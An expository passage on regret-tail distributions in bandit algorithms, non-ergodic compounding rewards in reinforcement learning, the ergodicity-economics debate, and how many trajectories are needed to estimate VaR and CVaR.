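Several algorithms reach this bound, at least for the family of reward distributions they were designed for. One is KL-UCB, which calculates the highest mean still plausible for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest value. With normal rewards, the value after n pulls of an arm is the arm's average plus √(2 log t / n), where t is the current round. Another is Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible mean for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Below, "optimised" describes algorithms that reach the bound.

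With normal rewards and large T, the regret of both algorithms follows a bell curve in most runs. In the example, this curve is centred on 37 with a standard deviation of 17, so a regret of 1,000 would be 56 standard deviations above the centre. But the curve describes only typical runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often such a large regret occurs.

### A tail as heavy as the mean allows

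Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that for many reward distributions every optimised algorithm has

P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between any small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. The sign ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides' logarithms tends to 1 as T grows, so the result gives the exponent but not the constant in front.

Regret has the same 1/x tail as a Cauchy distribution, a tail so heavy that the Cauchy mean is undefined. But regret over a fixed horizon T cannot exceed T times the largest gap, so it is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In this literature, "heavy" means that the probability of a regret proportional to T falls only as a power of T.

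The easy half of the theorem follows from Markov's inequality, by which P(R(T) > x) is at most the mean regret divided by x. An optimised algorithm has mean regret of order log T, so its tail can be no heavier than about (log T)/x. More surprisingly, the theorem shows that the tail is no lighter either. If the tail were exactly 1/x, each tenfold range of regret, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, would contribute equally to the mean. The mean would then grow with log T, which is the growth rate Lai and Robbins allow.

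### How the best arm gets left behind

Suppose the better arm's rewards average −m over its first n pulls, while the worse arm's average is close to its true mean of 0. KL-UCB does not pull the better arm again until √(2 log t / n) exceeds m, at about round exp(n·m²/2). If the better arm has been pulled once and gave a reward of −4, this is roughly round 3,000. The wait grows exponentially with the strength of the misleading evidence, while the probability of such evidence shrinks exponentially, so the probability of a long wait falls only as a power of its length.

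Fan and Glynn turn this into a proof by comparing two environments. In the real one, arm 1 has the higher mean, μ₁ > μ₂. In the other, arm 1 has a mean z below μ₂ and everything else is the same. The argument goes as follows:

1. In the second environment, arm 2 is the best. An optimised algorithm therefore pulls arm 1 only about n = log T / d(z, μ₂) times and spends nearly all the other rounds on arm 2.
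2. In the real environment, arm 1 can produce the same n poor rewards by chance. Their likelihood is lower by a factor of about exp(−n · d(z, μ₁)).
3. The algorithm sees only rewards, so if this happens it behaves exactly as it would in the second environment and neglects the arm that is really the best.

Substituting n gives

P(arm 2 gets nearly all the pulls) ≥ about T^(−d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂))

This holds for every z below μ₂, so the best bound comes from the z with the smallest ratio. For normal rewards the ratio is ((μ₁ − z)/(μ₂ − z))². With μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = 0, it is 2.25 at z = −1, 1.21 at z = −5 and 1.02 at z = −50. It tends to 1 as z goes to −∞, which gives the exponent −1.

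A lucky worse arm is much less likely to cause large regret than an unlucky better arm. The algorithm keeps pulling an arm that looks good, so the worse arm would have to stay lucky over a number of pulls proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn prove that when regret is large, the worse arm's average is almost always close to its true mean. Under the commitment rule, however, a lucky worse arm contributes as much to large regret as an unlucky better one, because the rule stops updating its estimates of both arms once it commits.

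When the arms are well separated, it can take a very long horizon to get close to the limit. At z = −5 and T = 10,000, the first step requires 0.7 of a pull. A single bad first reward would have to be about −4.3 or lower to keep KL-UCB from pulling the better arm again in all 10,000 rounds. The probability of such a reward is about one in 1.2 million, far below 1/10,000. In Fan and Glynn's simulations, the means were only 0.1 apart, and the measured exponents approached the predicted ones over the horizons they tried.

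With more than two arms, the third-best arm gets most of the pulls only if both better arms give unusually low rewards early on, which is much rarer than the best arm alone doing so. The top two arms therefore determine the exponent of the regret distribution's tail, although every worse arm adds to the mean regret.

### Which rewards lead to a 1/x tail

The exponent is exactly −1 when the ratio d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂) can be made arbitrarily close to 1 for every pair of means, a condition Fan and Glynn call discrimination equivalence. Roughly, this means that an arm can perform so badly that its rewards are almost equally strong evidence against both means. The condition holds for normal rewards with known variance and for continuous families with a lowest possible reward, such as the one built from the uniform distribution on [0, 1].

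The condition fails when the lowest reward has positive probability. If each arm gives a reward of 0 or 1, its worst possible run is all zeros, which is always stronger evidence against the higher mean than against the lower one. The exponent is then −log(1 − μ₁)/log(1 − μ₂). For success rates of 0.5 and 0.4 it is −1.36, which Fan and Glynn's simulations matched. The tail is lighter than 1/x but still a power of x. As the two rates get closer, the exponent approaches −1 again, and it is −1.03 for rates of 0.41 and 0.40. But choosing the worse of two such close arms adds little regret per round, so the largest possible regret is also smaller.

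A 1/x tail greatly increases any measure that penalises large regrets more than proportionally. Fan and Glynn show that the mean of R(T)^(1 + δ) grows at least roughly as fast as T^δ. Mean squared regret therefore grows about as fast as T, and the standard deviation about as fast as √T. When T rises from 10,000 to a million, log T grows by half and √T grows tenfold. A few extreme runs account for most of the variance, so this growth is consistent with the bell curve for typical runs.

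### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Mean regret grows as log T when the tail of the regret distribution falls as exactly 1/x, but it grows as a power of T if the exponent is even slightly above −1.

Assuming the wrong variance is enough to do this. If KL-UCB is run with an assumed reward variance of σ² when the true variance is σ₀², the exponent becomes −σ²/σ₀². If the true variance is four times the assumed one, the exponent is −0.25 and the mean regret grows at a rate close to T^0.75. But if the true variance is only 10% above the assumed one, the mean grows at about T^0.09, which doubles only when T grows about 2,000-fold.

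Correlated rewards have a similar effect even if the variance is correct, because bad luck then comes in streaks. In one of Fan and Glynn's models, each reward has correlation r with the previous reward from the same arm, and the exponent is at least −(1 − r)/(1 + r). This bound is −0.74 at r = 0.15 and −0.33 at r = 0.5. Fan and Glynn also calculated exponents for a best arm that gives a reward of 1 in 80% of pulls and a second-best arm that does so in 70%. The exponent is −1.34 if the best arm's rewards are independent. If the best arm instead gives a 1 half the time after a 0 and 87.5% of the time after a 1, its overall rate is still 80%, but the exponent is −0.58.

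These models assume that an arm's reward process advances only when the agent pulls that arm. A bad streak therefore pauses while the agent pulls other arms and may continue when the agent returns. If the streak could end in the meantime, the agent would more easily correct its low estimate of the arm.

### More exploration for a lighter tail

Fan and Glynn make the tail lighter by dividing the KL divergence in KL-UCB by 1 + b, where b > 0. For normal rewards, the bonus becomes √(2(1 + b) log t / n). The algorithm then explores 1 + b times as much, and the tail exponent is −(1 + b) or lower. In simulations with a horizon of 7,000 and b between 0 and 0.75, the exponents were close to these predictions.

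Mean regret also becomes 1 + b times as large, for large T. In the example with means 0.5 apart, setting b = 1 would raise it from about 37 to 74 while changing the tail from roughly 1/x to 1/x². Fan and Glynn prove that no algorithm can avoid this increase, because any algorithm with a tail exponent of −(1 + b) or lower in every environment of a class must pull each worse arm at least 1 + b times as often as the Lai–Robbins bound requires.

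The extra exploration also lets an algorithm built for variance σ² keep its logarithmic mean regret as long as the true variance is at most (1 + b)σ². Guarding against correlated rewards takes more exploration. Fan and Glynn needed 2.9 times the standard amount to get an exponent of about −1.1 at r = 0.45. This worked in simulation, but they have no proof for that reward model.

### The trade-off between mean regret and tail risk

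Raising b makes the exponent steeper, but the tail remains a power of x. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, proved that this is true of every consistent algorithm. They call a tail light if the probability of a regret proportional to T falls at least as fast as exp(−T^c) for some c above 0, and no consistent algorithm has one. (Their usage is looser than the standard definition, which would still count exp(−√x) as heavy.)

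The reason becomes clear in their later work. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, consider two arms with normal rewards and again compare a real environment with one in which the best arm has become the worse of the two. For any x below the largest possible regret,

log P(regret above x in the real environment) ≥ −C · (mean regret in the other environment)

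for large T, where C does not depend on T. Mean regret in the other environment measures how often the algorithm tries an arm that looks bad. The chance of being misled about that arm can fall no faster than exponentially in the number of tries. If the algorithm spends only log T on such checks, the bound is a power of T. To get an exponentially small tail, it has to spend a power of T.

How much it has to spend depends on which mean regret matters. One can fix the arms and let T grow, as Lai and Robbins do, or choose the hardest possible arms for each T. In the second case, even the best algorithms have a mean regret of order √T, because the hardest arms are so close together that it takes most of the horizon to tell them apart. Suppose mean regret may grow as fast as T^f for fixed arms, or as fast as T^w for the hardest arms. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable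 probabilities of a large regret x are:

| Limit on mean regret | Horizon known in advance | Horizon unknown |
|---|---|---|
| T^f for fixed arms | exp(−T^f) | exp(−x^f) |
| T^w for the hardest arms | exp(−x/T^(1−w)) | exp(−x/T^(1−w)) |

For the hardest arms, an algorithm can achieve the standard optimum w = 1/2 while keeping the probability of regret proportional to T at about exp(−√T). It can therefore have both the best worst-case mean regret and a light tail, provided it accepts regret that grows faster than logarithmically on easier problems.

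For fixed arms, knowing the horizon T can make a large difference. With f = 1/2, T = 10,000 and x = 400, the exponent is about −100 if the algorithm knows T and −20 if it doesn't. An algorithm that knows T can explore more heavily from the start. Without knowing T, it must keep its mean regret low at every round in case that round is the last, so it has explored only a limited amount by the time its regret can reach 400. The advantage of knowing T disappears for regrets close to T. If an algorithm has to meet both limits on mean regret, knowing T can also help with the hardest arms.

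Simchi-Levi and colleagues give algorithms that match these limits. When T is known, they use successive elimination, which pulls all the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its plausible range lies entirely below another's. After n pulls, the range's width is the smaller of two quantities, one proportional to √(T^f/n) and the other to T^w/n. The first is smaller early on and keeps the range wide, so the algorithm is slow to drop an arm after a bad start. The second becomes smaller after about T^(2w−f) pulls and shrinks faster, so the algorithm does not keep weak arms for too long.

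When T is unknown, elimination no longer gives a light tail, so the paper uses an upper-confidence method with t in place of T. This lets an arm that did badly early on be chosen again later. With f above 0, a wrong guess about the variance changes only the constants in the paper's bounds, not the growth rates.

Over practical horizons, a small power of T may be little larger than log T. At T = 10,000, T^0.25 is 10 and log T is 9.2. At T = 1,000,000, they are 32 and 14. The constants and logarithmic factors in the bounds could easily matter more than this difference, so the growth rates alone are not enough to choose an algorithm.

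### More general rewards

Fan and Glynn's exact results cover single-parameter families of distributions. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much broader classes. Its algorithm, a generalised form of KL-UCB, reaches the lowest possible mean regret for each class, and Panda and Agrawal prove that the tail of its regret distribution is never heavier than about 1/x. If the class satisfies a general version of discrimination equivalence, the tail is exactly that heavy on the logarithmic scale.

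The class of all distributions on a fixed interval and the class of all distributions with a known bound on some moment of order above 1 are both widely studied, but neither satisfies the condition. One counterexample is a best arm whose reward is always exactly 1. Its early rewards can't be unusually low, so the argument about early bad luck does not apply to it.

This doesn't conflict with Fan and Glynn's result for the uniform family on [0, 1], because the condition depends on the class of distributions that the algorithm has to allow for. If any distribution on [0, 1] is possible, more distributions could explain an arm's poor start than if the algorithm could assume one narrow family, so it has to explore more.

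When the condition fails, a lighter tail is possible but not guaranteed for every set of arms. For the two broad classes, a gap remains between Panda and Agrawal's upper bound and the known lower bound. They find the exact exponent only when rewards come from a known, finite set of values. In that case, the exponent matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound, even though the condition fails.

### Regret in tasks with many states

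In a Markov decision process, an agent's actions also affect which states it reaches, so bad luck can mislead it about where an action leads. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns over K episodes, each a single trajectory of H steps. They measure each episode's regret as the best policy's expected return minus that of the policy the agent used, so an unlucky trajectory does not add to that episode's regret.

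Khodadadian and Moharrami's main algorithm is a version of UCBVI, which estimates the transition probabilities from experience, adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, and plans as if the resulting values were correct. The standard bonus grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes, K. Theirs grows with a power of K, so that after n tries it is roughly proportional to √((S + K^f)/n), where S is the number of states and f is between 0 and 1. As in the bandit case, a larger f means more exploration, a higher bound on mean regret and a lighter tail.

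The resulting bound on P(regret ≥ x) has two parts. Above a baseline, it falls like the tail of a normal distribution, at about exp(−x²/(H³K)). Beyond a threshold of order H^1.5 · K^((1+f)/2), it levels off at about exp(−K^f), which is the chance that the agent's estimates are so wrong that there is no useful limit on the regret. If the agent does not know K in advance, the second part is about exp(−(x/H)^f) instead, which is weaker for moderate regrets, as in the bandit table. A similar two-part bound holds for a form of Q-learning when K is known.

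These are upper bounds only, so they don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable in such tasks. They are also very loose. The baseline is

128 · H³ · S · A · (0.35·S + μ·K^f) / gap

where A is the number of actions, μ is a tuning constant and gap is the smallest loss from any suboptimal action. Take a small task with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a gap of 0.1, and set f = 0.5 and μ = 1. The baseline is then higher than the largest possible regret until the agent has completed more than six trillion episodes. For smaller tasks or larger gaps the bound becomes useful sooner, but its main value is in showing how the tail depends on the exploration bonus.

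### Heavy-tailed rewards are a different problem

The term "heavy-tailed bandits" usually refers to bandits with heavy-tailed rewards, where arms occasionally give extreme rewards and a few outliers can distort an arm's average. Most algorithms for this setting need to know in advance how heavy the reward tails can be. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) studies how low the mean regret can be without that knowledge.

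Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes*, study the same difficulty in tasks with many states. Losses in their setting can have infinite variance, so their algorithm skips extreme losses in its estimates to limit their influence. When the transition probabilities are known and the loss distributions do not change, its mean regret grows only as log T. This result does not show how regret is spread over runs.

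Heavy-tailed rewards and heavy-tailed regret do not imply each other. Fan and Glynn's 1/x regret tail appears even when rewards are normally distributed or confined to [0, 1]. An extreme reward does not itself count as regret, because regret is calculated from the arms' means, not the rewards received. Using an average that resists outliers makes an arm's estimated mean more reliable, but an optimised algorithm can still abandon the best arm after a few rewards that are low but not extreme.

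## Rewards that compound

Rewards compound when each one is a percentage of what the agent already has, as investment returns are. The mean can then be far above almost every trajectory, even if the agent knows the rules perfectly. This is unlike the case of the bandit agents, which ended up with extreme regret because early bad luck misled them.

The standard example is a coin toss from Peters's *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019). An agent starts with 100 and tosses a fair coin each round, gaining 50% of its current total on heads and losing 40% on tails. The average change is +5%, so the mean total after T rounds is 100 · 1.05^T. But one heads and one tails, in either order, multiply the total by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After two rounds, the four equally likely totals are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but three of the four are below 100.

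After 100 rounds, the mean is about 13,150. The median trajectory has 50 heads and ends at 100 × 0.9^50, or about 0.5. About 1% of trajectories end above the mean, and they contribute about 98% of it. Half of the mean comes from trajectories with at least 72 heads, which occur about once in 160,000 runs.

### When rewards are ergodic

Rewards are ergodic if their average over many trajectories equals their average along one infinitely long trajectory, with probability 1:

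E[r_t] = lim (1/T) Σ r_t, as T → ∞

In the coin toss, the left side grows by 5% a round without limit, while the right side is 0 because almost every trajectory shrinks towards 0. If the coin instead added 50 points or removed 40, whatever the current total, and the total could fall below 0, both sides would be 5. The first toss is the same in both games, but after 100 rounds only 14% of trajectories are below 100 in the additive game, compared with 86% in the compounding game.

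Reinforcement learning researchers more often apply the word "ergodic" to the environment, meaning that the agent's starting state eventually stops mattering. If an environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and each reward depends only on the current state and action, then the long-run average reward in a single run matches the average across runs. This result doesn't cover the coin toss, because the reward there depends on the agent's running total, which has no upper limit.

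Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, show that rewards can be ergodic when the environment is not. An agent that never leaves its starting state and always receives 1 is a simple case. (For the reverse, they give rewards of +1 and −1 at random. This example fails, because the total wanders but the average reward per step still tends to 0.)

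### The stake that grows fastest

If the agent stakes a share F of its total in each round, heads multiplies the total by 1 + 0.5F and tails by 1 − 0.4F. The mean grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F per round, so an agent that maximises the mean stakes everything.

Along one long trajectory, about half of the tosses are heads, so the logarithm of the total grows per round by

g(F) = ½ log(1 + 0.5F) + ½ log(1 − 0.4F) = ½ log(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²)

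The expression in the last bracket is largest where its derivative, 0.1 − 0.4F, is zero, which gives F = 0.25. The long-run growth factor is then √1.0125, a gain of about 0.6% a round. The rule of choosing the stake that maximises long-run growth is called the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly. Above F = 0.5, g is negative and the agent loses nearly everything in the long run, even though the odds are in its favour.

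| Stake | Long-run growth per round | Median after 100 rounds | Mean after 100 rounds | Share ending below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.47% | 159 | 186 | 18% |
| 25% | 0.62% | 186 | 346 | 31% |
| 50% | 0% | 100 | 1,181 | 46% |
| 100% | −5.1% | 0.5 | 13,150 | 86% |

The growth-optimal stake improves the typical trajectory, but nearly a third of trajectories still end with a loss, and the worst fifth do better with a stake of 12.5%.

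### What a standard algorithm learned

Baumann and colleagues trained Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, to choose the stake, using default settings and 100,000 episodes. They then ran the policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds. They repeated this with two other rewards, the change in the logarithm of the total and a transformation that the agent learned from data. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

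| Reward used in training | Median after 1,000 rounds | Mean after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the total | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of the total | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |
| None (constant stake of 25%) | 49,800 | 24.8 million |

Training on the plain reward ruined the typical trajectory, as the theory predicts, and gave the lowest mean over the 100 runs. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same policy a million times, the larger sample included some rare large wins, which raised the mean to about 48,000, higher than the mean for the logarithmic reward.

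None of the trained agents fully achieved its goal. Staking everything in every round maximises the mean but would give a median of about 10^−21, so PPO had not learned that policy. The agent with the logarithmic reward was too cautious, and its results were close to those of a constant 10% stake, which would give a median of about 5,400 and a mean of about 14,700. Baumann and colleagues report that agents with transformed rewards sometimes got stuck at a stake of zero. The experiment shows that changing the reward greatly helps the typical trajectory, but the exact scores also reflect how well PPO learned.

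### Transforming the rewards

The logarithm works because it turns multiplication into addition. With a fixed stake, each round adds one of two fixed amounts to the logarithm of the total, R, however large R is. These transformed rewards are ergodic, and over a trajectory they add up to log R(T) − log R(0). The algorithm still maximises a mean, but it is the mean of this sum instead of the mean of the total.

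In most tasks, nobody knows the right transformation in advance. Baumann and colleagues estimate it from a trajectory by measuring how the size of the next reward varies with the current return. If v(u) is the variance of the next reward when the return so far is u, the transformation is

h(x) = ∫ 1/√v(u) du, with u running up to x

This compresses the scale wherever rewards vary widely. When the player stakes everything on the coin toss, the next reward is 0.5u or −0.4u, so its standard deviation is 0.45u. The method therefore recovers the logarithm, with h(x) equal to log(x)/0.45 plus a constant. In practice, the method uses the average squared reward in place of the variance, and fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the squared rewards so that the estimate is always positive.

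The exponential transformation common in risk-averse reinforcement learning did worse. It led PPO to stake nothing, which avoids ruin but gives up all growth. Baumann and colleagues explain that this transformation suits returns that grow more and more slowly, unlike compounding returns, which grow faster and faster.

They also tested the learned transformation on two standard control tasks, with five runs each, by changing the tasks after training. In cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they doubled the pole's length and the length of the episode, and the transformation helped slightly. In reacher, where a jointed arm has to reach a target, they made one link 50% longer. The agent trained with the transformation coped, while the standard agent ended up close to the minimum reward.

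Neither result is clear evidence about compounding. In cart-pole, each step before the pole falls earns a reward of 1, so returns already grow linearly and the ideal transformation would leave them unchanged. Baumann and colleagues call the task non-ergodic because a fall ends the episode, but a logarithm or similar transformation does not address that. Coping with a longer link is also a different problem from having a few huge returns dominate the mean.

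### Rewarding growth directly

The method above needs a trajectory of returns before it can estimate the transformation. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid this by adding an estimate of growth to the usual objective:

(1 − λ) · (expected discounted return) + λ · (long-run growth rate)

When returns compound, the average growth factor per step over N steps is the geometric mean of the individual growth factors, (R(t + N)/R(t))^(1/N). But this ratio can mislead when returns are negative, since two negative numbers have a positive ratio. Sheng and Baumann therefore add up the rewards over N steps, take the N-th root of the sum's absolute value and restore its sign.

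This makes the estimate easier to compute, but it is no longer a growth rate. Doubling all the amounts in a task multiplies the estimate by 2^(1/N), but would leave a growth rate unchanged. With N = 2, the term is a signed square root of two steps' reward, which mainly reduces the influence of large rewards.

Sheng and Baumann tested the method on cart-pole and on a spacecraft landing task, over 100 episodes for each value of λ. It beat standard multi-step Q-learning at every non-zero λ in the landing task and at most values in cart-pole. Both the median and the mean rose. The higher mean suggests that the standard method had not found the best policy for its own objective, so part of the benefit may come from easier learning. In the landing task, the new method used non-overlapping blocks of steps, while the baseline, as they describe it, used overlapping ones. With λ = 1, the method also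 learns a winning strategy in the coin toss.

### Training over repeated rounds

Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, leave the reward alone and make each training episode longer. In one of their games, a safe action multiplies the agent's wealth by 1.2, while a risky one halves it with probability p and doubles it otherwise. The two actions have the same mean when

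1.2 = 0.5p + 2(1 − p), which gives p = 0.53

They have the same long-run growth when

log 1.2 = p · log 0.5 + (1 − p) · log 2, which gives p = 0.37

Between these values, the risky action has the higher mean, but the safe action grows faster. Agents that made one decision per episode switched to the safe action near 0.53. When agents made several decisions in a row, the switching point moved towards 0.37.

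In another game, the agent chose what share of its wealth to invest. The investment tripled with probability p and otherwise lost 80%. An agent that maximises the mean invests everything once p exceeds 0.29, while the Kelly share at p = 0.5 is 37.5%. Verbruggen and colleagues trained agents with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds per episode, and agents trained with more rounds invested closer to the Kelly share.

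This is surprising because more rounds do not change which policy has the highest mean. With 20 rounds and p = 0.5, investing everything multiplies wealth by about 12,000 on average, but a trajectory with ten wins and ten losses keeps only 0.6% of its starting wealth. About 87% of that mean comes from trajectories with at least 18 wins, which occur about once in 5,000 runs. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that an agent mostly experiences typical outcomes in training, so it underestimates the mean and therefore finds the growth-optimal policy.

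Their training settings probably strengthen this effect. The optimiser limits how far one extreme trajectory can move the policy. In the game with the safe action, the loss function also penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square, which pulls value estimates from the mean towards the median. These settings cannot fully explain the effect, since Verbruggen and colleagues had earlier found the same shift in simpler agents without neural networks. A remedy that depends on the agent missing rare wins could weaken as training data increases, whereas a logarithmic reward has the right optimum regardless of how much data the agent collects.

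Researchers have tested all three remedies only in fairly simple environments. There is no established measure of how non-ergodic the usual benchmarks are, so it is unclear how much the remedies should help elsewhere.

### The delivery robot

In another example from this literature, a delivery robot chooses between two routes on each trip. The fast route has a reward of 90 but a 1% chance of destroying the robot, and the safe route has a reward of 80. If the robot earns nothing for the trip that destroys it, the fast route's average reward is 89.1 per trip, so it looks better. But a robot that always takes the fast route is eventually destroyed, so its average reward over an infinitely long trajectory is 0, compared with 80 for the safe route.

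Unlike the coin toss, this is not a case in which expected total reward points the wrong way. Over n trips, always taking the fast route gives an expected total of

90 · (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^n) = 8,910 · (1 − 0.99^n)

The safe route yields a total of 80n after n trips. After 22 trips, the fast route's expected total is still slightly higher, 1,767 compared with 1,760. The safe route overtakes it at 23 trips, and the gap keeps widening. The fast route's expected total never exceeds 8,910, which the safe route passes on its 112th trip.

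The mistake is to average the reward of a single trip and ignore the later trips that a destroyed robot can't make. An ordinary Bellman equation accounts for those lost trips. If V is the expected reward from all later trips, the fast route is better only when 0.99 · (90 + V) is more than 80 + V, which means V is below 910. With a fixed number of trips, the best plan is to take the safe route until the last 11 trips and the fast route after that. With no fixed end, the safe route is better whenever the discount factor is above about 0.92.

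In the coin toss, looking further ahead makes the problem worse, because betting everything maximises the expected total at every horizon. A designer who dislikes the result has to change the score. For the robot, counting reward over the whole trajectory is enough.

### Is expected value the wrong target?

Peters uses the coin toss to argue much more broadly that economics went wrong by treating the mean over possible outcomes as if it described what happens to one person over time. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) propose instead that people maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth. They call this approach ergodicity economics.

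In mainstream economics, expected utility theory holds that people choose the option with the highest mean of u(x), where the utility function u describes how much they value wealth x, rather than the option with the highest expected money. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), a blog post that sides with the economists, quotes a news report that describes the coin toss as having positive expected utility. The expected money is positive, but with logarithmic utility the expected change in utility is about −0.05 a round, so someone with that utility would refuse to stake everything.

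Economists also reply that maximising growth is the same as maximising expected logarithmic utility. The formula for g(F) above is already the mean of a logarithm. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, works this out for an investor who splits money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with mean return μ and volatility σ. The growth-optimal share in the risky asset is (μ − r)/σ². For a standard family of utility functions with risk aversion γ, the best share is

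(μ − r)/(γσ²)

A growth-optimal investor and an investor with relative risk aversion γ choose the same portfolio only when γ = 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. If the risky asset has a mean return of 7% and volatility of 20%, and the safe return is 2%, the growth-optimal investor borrows money to hold 125% of their wealth in the risky asset, while an investor with γ = 3 holds 42%.

In the coin toss, the same utility functions give stakes of 50%, 25% and about 12.5% for γ equal to 0.5, 1 and 2. These stakes do not depend on the number of rounds, so a long horizon alone does not make 25% the right choice for everyone. The best argument for 25% is that it almost always ends up ahead eventually. After 10,000 rounds, it is ahead of a 12.5% stake on about 99.7% of trajectories. Someone with γ = 2 still prefers the smaller stake, because it is ahead on the few trajectories where money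 is scarce and matters most. The disagreement is therefore about whether being almost certain to end ahead is enough reason to choose a stake.

Peters accepts the mathematical equivalence but says the two theories explain the function differently. In expected utility theory, u reflects a person's psychology, while in ergodicity economics it depends on how wealth changes and is logarithmic when gains multiply and linear when they add. Baumann and colleagues add that the ergodicity explanation can apply to machines, which have no psychology. The function it gives is therefore a useful default for a designer who cares about long-run growth, though the designer can still have reasons to want more or less caution than the logarithm provides.

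Peters also objects to expectations themselves, arguing that they average over copies of a person in "parallel universes". Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) answer in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that any choice under uncertainty involves imagining outcomes that may never happen. Expected utility applies even to a choice made only once, so it requires no assumption about averages over time.

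Peters notes that the average is physically real in one case, when many agents share their winnings. If just three agents in the coin toss stake everything on separate coins and divide the total equally after every round, their long-run growth is about +1.6% a round, compared with −5.1% for an agent on its own.

Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which growth is a poor guide. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving a thousandth of a cent at the end. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 each round with probability 99.99%, but otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. Process A has the higher average growth rate, yet process B gives a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million. The example only works over a few rounds, because the huge loss in process B becomes almost certain over a long enough run. Maximizing logarithmic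 utility also means choosing process A, so it has the same problem.

Evidence from human behaviour has not settled the dispute. Peters cites an experiment in which neuroscientists in Copenhagen gave people about $150 to gamble with. Participants made 312 choices between gambles with fixed dollar amounts and another 312 between gambles with fixed percentages. In one of the percentage choices, the first option was a coin toss for +100% or −70%, and the second was a coin toss for +30% or −20%. The first has the higher mean, at +15% against +5%, but only the second grows in the long run. Participants were more cautious with percentages, as ergodicity economics predicts.

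Doctor and colleagues respond that only ten randomly chosen rounds counted towards the payment, and that the experimenters replaced sequences that would have produced a negative payment or one above about $560. They argue that expected utility theory should therefore apply to the final payment, not to each round. They add that percentage gambles are harder to work out, which could also make people more cautious.

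Toda is harsher, accepting that the investment rule is testable but arguing that ergodicity economics offers few other predictions. One of Toda's examples is a person who earns income, spends some of it and invests the rest over three periods of life. An economist can use standard theory to solve this problem after specifying the person's preferences, income and investment returns, but can't work out how much the person should spend in each period from a growth rate alone.

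## How many trajectories it takes to see the tail

The tail figures for policies A and B come from their full distributions. In practice a researcher has only a batch of trajectories, and a small batch often contains no bad ones. If a policy fails on 1% of trajectories, a batch of 20 has a 0.99^20, or 82%, chance of containing no failures. A batch of 200 still contains none 13% of the time. A researcher needs 299 trajectories for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 2,995 if the failure rate is 0.1%.

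The same arithmetic can bound the failure rate when no failures have been observed. If the true failure rate is p, n trajectories contain no failures with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n.

| Trajectories without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
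| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These bounds assume that the trajectories are independent and that the policy will later face the same conditions. They also apply only to how often failures happen, not how bad they are.

A small batch can also miss rare successes, which is why it usually understates the mean of the compounding coin toss.

### Estimating VaR and CVaR

To estimate both measures, sort the n scores from lowest to highest, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. If αn is a whole number m, then

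VaR(α) ≈ xₘ and CVaR(α) ≈ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ)/m

With 200 trajectories and α = 0.05, the VaR estimate is the tenth-lowest score and the CVaR estimate is the mean of the ten lowest scores. The other 190 trajectories only help locate the cutoff.

CVaR estimates are therefore noisier than estimates of the mean. The table shows how many times more trajectories it takes to estimate CVaR as precisely as the mean, assuming normally distributed scores and large n.

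| Share α | Trajectories in the tail, out of 1,000 | Trajectories needed, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 2.3 times |
| 0.05 | 50 | 6.1 times |
| 0.01 | 10 | 21 times |

The last column rises more slowly than 1/α because the low scores of a normal distribution lie close together. CVaR is much harder to estimate when the low scores come from rare disasters. Suppose a policy scores 10 on 99% of trajectories and −1,000 on the other 1%. Its true CVaR(0.05) is −192, but the estimate from 200 trajectories depends almost entirely on how many disasters the batch contains.

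| Disasters in 200 trajectories | Probability | Estimated CVaR(0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 10 |
| 1 | 27% | −91 |
| 2 | 27% | −192 |
| 3 | 18% | −293 |
| 4 or more | 14% | −394 or lower |

The estimate also tends to be too optimistic. With 20 normally distributed scores and α = 0.05, it is the lowest score, which is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, whereas the true CVaR is 2.06 standard deviations below.

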